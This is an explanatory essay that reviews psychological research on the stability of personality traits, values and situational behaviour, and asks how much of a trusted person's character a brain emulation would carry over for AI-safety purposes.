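# How stable one person's motives and character are, and what an emulation of that person would carry over

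## What it would mean for one person to have a stable core

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The resulting individual is an emulated person. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how engineers would scan a brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful, it behaves essentially like the original brain.

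Nobody has come close to emulating a human being. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe models of a roundworm that reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce the known activity of certain circuits. A sceptical memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, quotes Schons's guess that a first human model might arrive by the late 2040s but could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

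An emulation differs from a good imitation in how it produces its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that there is none, because it runs the same chain of causes as the brain that wrote the diary. It should therefore behave as the person would even in situations that no record covers, which is the property that interests people who worry about advanced AI.

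They reason roughly that an AI system built from scratch could end up with almost any goals, and that it is hard to check which, whereas human beings are more familiar. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk prepared with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulated people "a relatively known quantity" next to AI systems, since they have our values. According to the 2026 memo, the most common proposal for using emulations is to copy trusted individuals and run the copies at digital speed during a critical period. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones*, Shulman (2012) writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulated copy of its writer would not scheme against the original, even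 if the copy ran much faster.

The same reasoning can also produce a worry, because the outcome depends on whose brain is emulated. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene, who works on emulation, asked at a workshop what would happen if the one person uploaded were a bad actor who then came to dominate everybody else.

All this assumes that the trusted person has a single character that stays the same when their surroundings change. An emulated person's surroundings would change enormously, and the memo's writer doubts that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in them. Better engineering would not remove this doubt. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to behave differently from the original because of random noise, as long as its behavior stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. If the original's range is wide, a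 faithful copy's range is wide too. If a person is kind at home and ruthless in an emergency, their emulation would be too.

So the question is whether a human being has one motivational core, or a repertoire of selves that different circumstances bring out.

This is separate from the better-known puzzle of whether an upload would *be* the original person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that a perfect twin could have exactly the same qualities as him and still not be him, so he would still die even if the twin lived on. He leaves open whether an upload is more like survival or more like a twin. Someone who wants to rely on an emulated person's judgement doesn't need to settle this, because a twin with the same character would serve just as well. They have to work out how much they can infer about the twin's judgement from its having the same character.

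### Traits, states, values and the motivational core

A trait, such as conscientiousness, is a person's general tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. A state is how a person is thinking, feeling and acting at one moment, described in the same words as a trait. A quiet man who talks all evening at his sister's wedding is in an extraverted state, but he can still have an introverted trait. If a psychologist recorded his states at many random moments, their average would be one reasonable measure of the trait, and their spread would show how much he varies around that average.

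A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important in life, such as security or benevolence. People with different values can share a trait. For example, a conscientious tax inspector and a conscientious forger both check their work twice.

A person's motivational core is the set of goals, values and moral commitments that guides their choices across circumstances, if such a set exists. To count as a core, the set must both stay the same and actually guide those choices. Someone might rank honesty first on every questionnaire for forty years and still lie whenever a superior pressures them. Their stated values are stable, but something else guides their choices in those situations. The proposals for trusted emulations need a core that meets both conditions. An emulated person merely becoming more talkative would be little cause for concern.

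### Four things that go by the name of stability

Psychologists usually report stability as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of scores go together, for example the same people's scores in two different years. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the group average on the first list and multiply it by the same person's distance from the average on the second. Add up these products for everybody. Then divide by a number that depends only on how spread out the two lists are, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

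r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a person's score on the first list, y is their score on the second, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, and Σ means "add up over all the people". *r* is positive when people who are above average on one list tend to be above average on the other. It is 1 when the lists match perfectly, 0 when one list doesn't help predict the other, and −1 when the order is exactly reversed.

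The values in between are harder to picture. If both lists follow a bell curve and *r* is 0, half of the people who were above average the first time are above average the second time, as chance would give. The figure is 60% when *r* is 0.3, 67% at 0.5, 75% at 0.7, and 86% at 0.9. Even at 0.7, a quarter of the people who started above average are below it the second time.

A claim about "stable personality" might mean at least four things. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another on a trait over time, expressed as a correlation. Mean-level change is the average rise or fall of a trait in a group over time. Cross-situational consistency is how far people keep their relative position on a kind of behaviour across situations. An if-then profile is a person's lasting pattern of acting one way in one kind of situation and another way in another.

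An invented example shows how these differ. Three people receive scores out of 10 for how firmly they hold to an opinion when someone objects, once with their boss and once with their friends, in two different years.

| Person | Year 1, boss | Year 1, friends | Year 1 average | Year 2, boss | Year 2, friends | Year 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
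| Chloe | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Group | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By yearly average, Ben is firmest, then Ana, then Chloe, in both years. The correlation between the years is 1, so rank-order stability is perfect, but everyone has changed, since each score has gone up by one point. The correlation does not show this because it uses only distances from the group average, which has gone up by the same amount. A war could make everyone in a town harsher by the same amount and leave *r* at 1.

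Cross-situational consistency, meanwhile, is very poor. In year 1 the three people's distances from the average are −3, 1 and 2 with the boss, and 3, 1 and −4 with friends. The products are −9, 1 and −8, which sum to −16, and dividing by √(14 × 26), or about 19.1, gives an *r* of −0.84. Anyone who assumed that these three behave among friends as they do at work would do worse than by guessing at random. Yet all three are predictable. Ana gives way to her boss and stands firm with her friends, Chloe does the reverse, and both do so again a year later, so their if-then profiles are intact.

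Suppose instead that in year 2 Ana scores 9 with her boss and 3 with her friends. Her average and the group average are both still 6, and the ranking by yearly average is unchanged. A study that used only those averages would report that Ana had kept exactly the same rank, but her boss would think she had become a different person.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its characteristics match the real person's, and propose measuring it with a large battery of standard tests. They think it reasonable to expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after an upload, so they suggest testing straight afterwards. Comparing the two then could show that the copy resembles the original on that day, but not how much the original varies from one setting to another, unless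 the testers had also observed the original in those settings.

### Why a percentage does not describe a person

Rank-order stability, mean-level change and cross-situational consistency are all statistics about groups. Nobody can calculate a correlation between people from Ana alone. Much of the best-known evidence on whether people keep to their values is also about groups. It gives the percentage of people who did one thing or the other, and it is easy to read too much into that figure.

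Suppose an experimenter gives 1,000 people, once each, an order they believe to be wrong, and 650 obey. Everyone might have a 65% chance of obeying, in which case a different group of about 650 would have obeyed on another day. Or 650 people might be certain to obey and the other 350 certain to refuse. A person's propensity, *p*, is the chance that they obey this order in this setting. A single round of the experiment shows only the average of *p*, which is 0.65 in both cases and in any number of cases between them.

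A second round would distinguish the two towns, if the first round didn't affect how people behaved in the second. In the first town, about 42% would obey both times (0.65 × 0.65), about 12% would refuse both times, and about 46% would obey once and refuse once. In the second town, nobody would switch. If obeying counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the correlation between the rounds equals the variance of *p* divided by 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0 in the first town and 1 in the second. A correlation of 0.3 would mean propensities differ quite a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points around the average of 65%.

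People remember the first round when they face a second, and they may have thought about little else since. So *p* mostly can't be estimated for a living individual, at least for dramatic one-off choices. Salamon imagines testing an emulated person repeatedly, restarting them from the same point each time. That could in principle give a direct estimate of *p*, though only for the situations the testers thought to stage.

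Someone who plans to copy a trusted person needs to know which town that person lives in. In the first town, choosing carefully doesn't help, because a person who refused last time is as likely to obey next time as anyone else. In the second, a person who refused once will always refuse, and so will an emulation of them. The stakes also grow with the number of copies. If someone makes 1,000 copies of one person, and noise lets the copies behave differently, around 650 of them will obey in the first town. In the second, either all of them will obey or none will, so choosing the wrong person would produce 1,000 copies that obey.

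Even in the second town, people may not have a motivational core. The 350 are certain to refuse *this* order in *this* setting, but a different voice or a different room might make some of them certain to obey. The remaining dispute is about what *p* depends on, and there are four main views.

On the first view, behaviour depends mostly on the person, who has one core of traits and values that changes slowly and stays with them in any situation. According to situationism, features of the situation explain behaviour better than broad character traits do, so the same pressure makes very different people act alike. A third view accepts that behaviour varies with the situation but holds that each person has their own lasting pattern of variation, called an if-then profile. On the last view, a person is made up of several self-states, which are organised sets of feelings, memories, motives and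 ways of relating to others, and what the person does depends on which of them is active.

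## The view that a person has one stable core

The psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae have defended this view most firmly. In 1994 they published a chapter on whether adult personality is "set like plaster", and they have long argued that it mostly is. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), they also regard values as surface expressions of a person's basic traits. If they are right, a person's motivational core lies in a handful of traits, and anyone who measured those traits well would know most of what an emulation of that person would be like.

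Later research has found that character is less fixed than once thought, but the case for a stable core requires only that people keep roughly the same place relative to others over long periods, and that this place predicts what they go on to do.

### The five broad traits

Most researchers group personality traits under five broad ones, known as the Big Five or the five-factor model. Openness covers intellectual curiosity, imagination and a feeling for art. Conscientiousness covers organisation, productivity and responsibility. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust. Neuroticism covers a tendency towards anxiety, depression and emotional volatility, and the opposite end of the scale is called emotional stability.

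Researchers usually find such traits by giving many people a long list of questions and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to see which answers go together. The method looks for groups of answers that are as independent of each other as possible, so knowing that someone is conscientious reveals little about whether they are open to new ideas. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Personality Trait Stability and Change* that some traits don't fit easily into the five. One candidate for a sixth is honesty and humility. Leaving it out is a problem here, because whoever chooses a person to emulate would want to know first how honest that person is.

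The five traits predict how people's lives go. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that conscientious and emotionally stable people tend to fare better in many areas of life, and that traits often predict outcomes better than social class or cognitive ability does. Traits could hardly do this if they did not guide people's choices at all.

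### How well people keep their place

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combines 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that measured the same people twice. Correlations are lower when the gap between measurements is longer, so the paper adjusts them all to a gap of 6.7 years. Average rank-order stability was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. On these figures, a person's character sets slowly, and a 55-year-old is a much safer choice for emulation than a 20-year-old.

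*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer meta-analysis led by Bleidorn, covers studies published since 2005, with 189 samples and 178,503 people for rank-order stability. Stability again rose steeply in early life but showed little sign of rising further after age 25. Narrow traits, such as one component of conscientiousness, were also less stable than broad ones. A person choosing whom to emulate may therefore gain less by waiting for a candidate to reach middle age than Roberts and DelVecchio's figures imply, and may learn less from a narrow trait that matters for the job than from a broad one.

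Bleidorn and colleagues put the rank-order stability of personality traits over ten years at between 0.4 and 0.6. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), the longest test, compared the answers of 1,795 Americans in adolescence with their answers 50 years later. Bleidorn and colleagues cite it for stabilities of around 0.2 over 30 years or more. That is low, but the participants started as teenagers, when traits are least settled, so a study that started with 40-year-olds would probably find more stability.

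The decline also seems to slow down. *Are Some People More Consistent?* (Wright and Jackson, 2022) describes earlier work by Fraley and Roberts in which the correlation fell quickly at first and then flattened out at about 0.25, however long the gap between measurements. If people's traits drifted at random, the correlation would keep falling towards zero. If some part of a person never changes, it should level off above zero. This levelling off may be the best single piece of evidence in this literature for a core, although a correlation of 0.25 means the core is small.

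A ten-year correlation of 0.6 still allows a lot of change. If scores follow a bell curve, about 30% of the people who start above average on a trait will be below average ten years later. Exceptional scores are expected to fall further toward the average. Suppose a candidate scores two standard deviations above average on conscientiousness, in roughly the top 2%. The best guess for their score in ten years is 1.2 standard deviations above average. Only about 16% of such people would still score as high as they first did, and about 7% would have fallen below average.

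### What measurement error does to the figures

Some of that fall comes from measurement error. A person who is in a bad mood or misreads a question will get a slightly wrong score. Someone with an extreme score is more likely than most to have had errors in that direction, so their next score will tend to be less extreme even if they haven't changed.

Psychologists describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the observed correlation is smaller than the true one by a fixed factor:

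r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

If a test has a reliability of 0.7 on both occasions, two measurements of people who had not changed would correlate at only 0.7. An observed ten-year correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.71, and an observed fifty-year correlation of 0.2 to about 0.29. To estimate measurement error, Damian and colleagues recruited a separate group of 38 people and measured them over a short period.

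A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for large surveys. In the eight panels that Wright and colleagues analysed, the average reliability of the five trait scales ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. Reliability is this low largely because the questionnaires are short. *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?*, a study of school pupils, points out that with only two questions per trait, a small change in how someone answers one of them shifts the whole score.

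Bleidorn and colleagues report that stability stays below 1 even after researchers correct for random error and the quirks of individual raters. Correcting for error also makes average change look larger, because error widens the spread of scores and so makes any shift a smaller fraction of that spread. When Wright and colleagues made this correction, their estimates of net change over the life span grew by about 14%. The correction therefore supports both sides, because people keep their rank relative to others better than the raw figures suggest and also change more as a group.

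### How far everyone moves together

Teenagers tend to dip in conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Young adults then become, on average, more emotionally stable, conscientious and agreeable, a pattern psychologists call the maturity principle. Some studies find that these gains reverse in very old age.

Not everyone accepted the evidence for this. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) criticized the best meta-analysis of the time for combining small studies that used different measures. It instead analyzed a large German panel that had used the same 15 questions since 2005, and concluded that personality had not changed significantly over 12 years. The criticism was partly right, since the 2022 meta-analysis found slightly smaller changes over the life span than earlier estimates, although emotional stability rose more than researchers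 had thought.

Wright and colleagues have now answered most of it. They combined that German panel with seven others from Germany, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands, for a total of 166,971 people, and separated the effects of age from those of birth year and survey year. The table below gives their estimates of average change between ages 15 and 90, in standard deviations. The last column translates each net change into a rough comparison, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

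| Trait | Net change, age 15 to 90 | Sum of all yearly changes, ignoring direction | Share of 15-year-olds whom the average 90-year-old outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 | 22% |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 | 29% |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 | 34% |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 | 59% |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 | 69% |

The sums of yearly changes look large, but they add up the size of every movement regardless of direction, so any noise in the estimates increases the total instead of cancelling out. The net changes are a better guide, and they are modest for a period of 75 years. A conscientious teenager does not usually become a careless pensioner, or vice versa.

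Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much each trait changes over a lifetime, along with 20 other things such as income, health and self-esteem. The five traits were among the seven things people thought changed least, though the panels showed them changing about as much as many of the others. This matters for emulation because people who hope a trusted person will stay trustworthy are presumably relying on the same intuition. But participants rated only average change. Someone who thinks their brother will always be the reckless one in the family is making a claim about rank, which the study didn't test.

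Group averages also hide people who move against the trend. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 longitudinal studies with 230,492 people, found that people differ in how they change on each of the five traits. The differences were largest in childhood and for neuroticism, but they appeared at every age and grew as the gap between measurements lengthened. If each person always returned to a set point, the differences should stop growing.

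Wright and Jackson asked whether some people are reliably more consistent than others, which is closer to what someone choosing a person to emulate wants to know. They used four data sets with 21,616 people, each measured between four and nine times over up to 12 years. For each person, they correlated the whole pattern of answers at one time with the pattern at another, which compares people with their past selves rather than with other people. Consistency was high on average, and some people were lastingly more consistent than others. In principle, then, a person's record could show whether they are one of the more consistent people, and that might matter more than how high they score.

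Wright and Jackson also looked at what keeps people consistent. One source is whatever stays constant throughout life, such as genes. Another is that people choose jobs, friends and places that suit them, which then reinforce the traits that led to the choice. They found that this second process increases consistency for a sizeable number of people. An emulated person would lose most of those surroundings on the first day, and might not be free to choose new ones. Part of what looks like stable character may therefore depend on surroundings that a brain scan doesn't copy.

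### Whether values last as long as traits

Values are closer than traits to what a motivational core would have to contain. The most widely used theory of values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Power and achievement are opposite benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). Openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity. People who care more about one side generally care less about the other.

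Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The average rank-order stability of nine of these values over the 12 years was 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. That is lower than the figures for traits, probably in part because of measurement error. The average correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and people's deepest goals presumably did not change that much in a year. If measurement error explained all of the first year's shortfall from 1, the true 12-year stability would be 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83. Some people must have really changed in that year, so the true figure must be below 0.83, but it is probably well above 0.44.

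Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70. A quarter of people had a correlation below 0.47, which means the order of their priorities had changed a good deal, and another quarter had one above 0.84. These figures somewhat overstate stability, because most of the panel ranked benevolence high and power low, so even two strangers' rankings would have partly matched.

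Change was greatest among Millennials, who were in their teens and twenties at the start, and absent in the oldest generation. For Millennials, the 12-year stability of benevolence was 0.25. The German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* show a similar pattern. Correlations between waves were around 0.5 when participants were in their twenties and 0.64 to 0.72 by their mid to late forties.

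Lake and colleagues compared the stability of values and traits in Australians whom they surveyed in 2017 and again in 2019. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for 20 narrow values and 0.75 for 15 narrow traits. They then estimated the correlation separately for people who rate a value high and people who rate it low. For most values, stability rose steeply with importance. At the 80th percentile of importance, the average correlation was 0.77 for values and 0.74 for traits. One explanation is that people act on the values that matter most to them, and acting on a value strengthens it.

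This supports the idea of a core, since the goals a person cares about most seem to be the ones that last. The details are less reassuring for anyone hoping to copy a kind person who has no interest in power. The two benevolence values, caring and dependability, were exceptions: their stability did not rise with importance, and was 0.50 for both at the 80th percentile. Lake and colleagues suspect that social norms push everyone to behave benevolently, whether or not they care much about it personally. Valuing power over resources had a stability of 0.92 among people who rated it high and 0.25 among those who rated it low. So someone who wants wealth and control will probably go on wanting them, but someone who doesn't may come to want them later.

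This study is limited evidence on its own. Only about 39% of the people who answered the values survey at the start were still taking part at the end, and they had already rated benevolence higher and power lower than those who left. The study also covered only two years.

### What changes traits and values, and by how much

Bleidorn and colleagues describe the effects of particular life events on personality traits as small and notoriously difficult to replicate. The most consistent findings concern early adulthood. People become more emotionally stable and more extraverted around their first romantic relationship, and more agreeable, conscientious and open when they leave school for college or work. Having a child has little measurable effect on the five traits when researchers compare new parents with similar people who had no children, though many parents describe it as transforming them.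 Major trauma also has no consistent effect on the traits.

Averages can also hide changes in individuals. If divorce makes half of people more anxious and the other half equally calmer, the average effect is zero. Bleidorn and colleagues and Wright and colleagues both report that people respond differently to the same event. This is a particular problem for emulation, because we can infer little about one specific person from the fact that a typical person comes through an upheaval unchanged, and waking up as software would be an upheaval with no precedent.

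A demanding environment that lasts for years may change personality more than a single event does. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports a rank-order stability of 0.56 over six years, which is ordinary for that age. But agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, more than three times the net change that Wright and colleagues found between 15 and 90, while conscientiousness fell by 0.25. The students were also getting older, so medical school can't explain all of the change, but people usually become more conscientious at that age.

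People can also change on purpose. Bleidorn and colleagues and Wright and colleagues both cite evidence that therapy and other targeted programmes can shift traits, although Wright and colleagues call it promising but initial. They put the largest changes in a group's average from one age to the next at about a tenth of a standard deviation, and say that studies of deliberate change find effects of a similar size. That is small, but a person who changed that much every year would move by a full standard deviation in a decade. An emulated person would have time for this, and they or their employer might want it.

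Values seem to change more in response to upheaval than traits do. Lake and colleagues list studies in which adults' values changed after major crises, life-changing events and emigration, and mention that programmes aimed at benevolence have changed it. Emigration is perhaps the closest studied parallel to being uploaded, since emigrants keep their brains but lose most of their former surroundings.

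Brain disease can change a person far more than any of this. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and some patients become callous or impulsive while still remembering who everyone is. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked the families of people with neurodegenerative diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character affected the answers most, and memory loss had little effect.

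These cases are some evidence for a stable core, since families could hardly notice the loss of a moral core that had never existed. But the disease also shows that a person's moral character depends on particular tissue and can be lost while memory stays. An emulation with small errors in the wrong regions could recall its childhood correctly and sound like the original, but no longer care about the same things. Memory is the easiest thing to check after an upload, but it would be a poor test of whether the person's moral character had carried over.

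### Whether a stable self-description means a stable person

Almost all of these studies rely on people describing themselves, and a person's self-description can stay the same even if their behavior changes. Trait researchers reasonably reply that other people's descriptions are stable too. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, ratings of a person's values by people who know them were no less stable over three years than the person's own. The two kinds of rating also agree fairly well, so people are clearly not making up their characters from nothing. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values*, by Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, found a median correlation between self-ratings and others' ratings of 0.47 for values and 0.51 for the five traits.

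However, ratings by outside observers do not support some of these findings. *Age differences in personality traits and social desirability* describes more than 10,000 ratings of people aged 14 to 29. Older participants rated themselves as more emotionally stable than younger ones, but the people who knew them mostly saw no such difference. The maturity principle may therefore partly reflect people getting better at describing themselves favourably.

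Stable ratings by observers are weaker evidence of a stable core than they seem, because observers usually see a person in only one kind of setting. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) found that teachers' ratings of pupils were generally more stable than the pupils' ratings of themselves. For boys' extraversion, the average correlation between consecutive waves was 0.83 for teachers and 0.57 for the boys. The teachers may have judged the pupils more accurately than the pupils judged themselves, but they may also have formed fixed opinions early, or watched the children behave the same way in the same classroom.

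The better test is whether a stated value predicts later conduct, and it gives some evidence for a stable core. Lake and colleagues cite their earlier work on people who prize tradition. Among those who rated it very highly, the value correlated at 0.66 with an index of matching behaviour two years later, against 0.20 among those who rated it very low. A goal that matters to someone seems to guide what they do in ordinary life. But people mostly keep up traditions among others who approve, so such a study can't show whether they would hold to a value when doing so required a sacrifice and someone in authority was telling them to drop it.

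Questionnaires cannot easily show how much a person's behavior varies between situations, because they ask what the person is like in general. Ana, who gives way to her boss but stands firm with her friends, has to average the two to answer, so her answers could stay the same for fifty years without showing that difference. But most of the choices for which someone would want a trusted emulation arise in a particular situation.

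## The view that situations decide

Situationists, who think that situations explain behaviour better than character does, put people in one situation and watch what they do. The philosopher Upton notes that experimenters usually change the situation in ways that look trivial, yet people respond by behaving dubiously or even appallingly.

In the book chapter *Character and Consistency* (Doris, 2002), the philosopher John Doris claims that a person in a given situation will, to a surprising extent, do roughly what most other people would do, though he writes that no situationist he knows of treats individual differences as nearly irrelevant. If he is right, choosing a trusted person to emulate achieves less than it seems to, because in a crisis the emulation would probably act much as anyone else would.

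### Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty

The oldest large body of evidence came from an attempt to improve moral education. In the 1920s many American schools taught virtues such as honesty, hoping that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. John D. Rockefeller funded Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May to measure children's conduct under controlled conditions (Fairchild, 2006). They published their results on deceit in 1928.

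The researchers gave about 11,000 pupils, mostly aged 8 to 16, chances to cheat, lie or steal at no apparent risk. In one kind of test, they collected exam papers, secretly copied them, and returned the originals with an answer key so that pupils could mark their own work. They then compared the two versions to find any altered answers. In another, pupils had to make marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and an impossibly good score meant they had peeked. Pupils also reported their own results in athletic contests, played party games in which they could cheat, handled boxes of coins, and answered questions about whether they had cheated earlier.

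The average correlation between different kinds of honesty test was about 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, a child who was more honest than average on one test had about a 57% chance of being more honest than average on another, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded, as Doris reports, that honesty is "a function of the situation" and not an "inner entity". Fairchild quotes May arguing in 1928 that habits are specific and transfer only to situations that share elements with those in which people formed them. Supervision was one such element. Time magazine reported that when May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated under the eyes of watchful teachers.

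Children were much more consistent when they took the same kind of test again. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett give a correlation of 0.79 between copying from an answer key in March and copying on a parallel test in October. That is about as high a correlation as one could get from any personality questionnaire over seven months. The children did have lasting dispositions, but a child's disposition to copy answers was a poor guide to whether the child would take coins from a box.

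The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2002 that some of these tests may not have measured honesty. A child who pockets loose change may believe that people can keep money they find, and a child who lies to keep a classmate out of trouble may see the lie as loyalty. Sreenivasan argued that a fair test would use only acts that the child also regards as dishonest. His objection weakens the evidence that children lack a trait of honesty. It helps less when someone relies on a trusted person's judgement, because that person may also have an unexpected idea of what honesty requires in a situation nobody has discussed with them.

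### Mischel's limit and the reply from averaging

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the research and concluded that the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and in another, or between a personality score and behaviour, rarely exceeds 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that a trait score accounts for about 9% of the variance in what people do on one occasion. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, quotes Mischel's verdict that, with the possible exception of intelligence, nobody had demonstrated highly general consistencies in behaviour, which made the idea of traits as broad dispositions "untenable".

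Some critics have overstated Mischel's view. The Conversation's *When bad ideas refuse to die* attributes to him the idea that only the situation determines behaviour, and replies that changeable weather does not mean there is no climate. But Doris quotes Mischel accepting that genes and experience produce "vast individual differences", and Mischel himself later looked for consistency in how a person responds to different situations. The comparison with climate is still useful, because climate is an average and the strongest reply to Mischel is also about averages.

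Seymour Epstein replied to this view in 1979. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for about a month. One day's record usually predicted another day's poorly, with correlations below 0.3, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at around 0.8.

The arithmetic behind this is the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose that each act reflects something constant in the person plus something specific to the occasion, and that the constant part accounts for a share *r* of the variance. Two single acts then correlate at *r*. When we average *k* acts, the constant part stays the same, but the occasional parts partly cancel out, and their variance falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The constant part therefore makes up a larger share of what remains, and that share is the correlation between two such averages:

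r(average of k acts) = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For 16 acts and *r* = 0.20, this is 3.2/4 = 0.80. The table below also shows how well an average predicts a single further act, measured by the correlation between them. That correlation is *r* divided by the square root of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*.

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
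|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Averaging many of a person's acts makes their general record very predictable, but it helps much less in predicting their next single act. The correlation between the average and that act can never exceed 0.45, however many earlier acts the average includes. Doris notes that Epstein himself called predicting particular behaviours in particular situations "usually hopeless".

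The formula also assumes that the acts come from a fair mixture of situations. Anyone who averages 16 acts from one setting will learn a lot about how the person behaves there and possibly little about how they behave elsewhere. Mischel and Philip Peake tested this in 1982 by observing 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending class and keeping tidy notes, among students at Carleton College. Averaging repeated observations raised the correlation of each behaviour with itself over time from about 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the correlation between different behaviours only from about 0.08 to 0.13.

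Epstein's side can still answer that 0.13 is not zero. By the same formula, a student's average over all 19 behaviours would correlate at about 0.74 with their average over 19 similar behaviours, so the students did differ in how conscientious they were overall. But somebody who had checked only a student's notes could have said very little about whether that student came to class.

The psychologist David Funder makes a different reply in W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*. He writes that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. Krahé calls this relative consistency, because only people's rank has to stay the same. Relative consistency is not enough for trust, since if pressure has led everybody in an office to falsify records,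 even the most honest person there is doing it.

### The hurried seminarians and the coin in the phone booth

Situationists also rely on experiments in which a small change greatly changed what people did. In a study published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men pass an injured traveller before a third man stops to help. The experimenters told some students that they were late, some that the people in the other building were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working for the experimenters.

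Of the students with time to spare, 5 of 8 offered some help (63%), as did 10 of the 22 who had to go straight over (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The students' questionnaire answers about their religious outlook did not predict who stopped. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference either, although 53% of those preparing to talk about the parable helped, against 29% of the others. With 40 students, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that they favoured an effect of the parable over no effect.

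The result for hurry also comes from small groups. If two more of the late students had stopped, the share who did would have been 30%. In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues, hurry again reduced helping, but mainly among students who believed that the experimenter badly needed their data. These students may have been torn between two people who were relying on them.

In 2004, Rachana Kamtekar made a similar point about how philosophers use such studies. On her account, a person's character is how they reason about all the demands of a situation, so whether they perform one expected act is a poor test of it. A seminarian who hurries past because people are waiting for him may be acting on a consistent concern for keeping his word. This is a fair defence of his character, but a person who reliably ranks their appointments above a sick stranger is not necessarily someone we would want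 to emulate, and the questionnaires had not shown which students would do so.

The most dramatic result comes from Alice Isen and Paula Levin's 1972 study of people leaving phone booths in shopping malls. They left a dime in the coin return of some phones. As each caller came out, a woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers. Of the 25 who did not, 1 helped. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with this study and concludes that a greedy person who finds the dime will probably help, while a caring person who doesn't find it probably won't.

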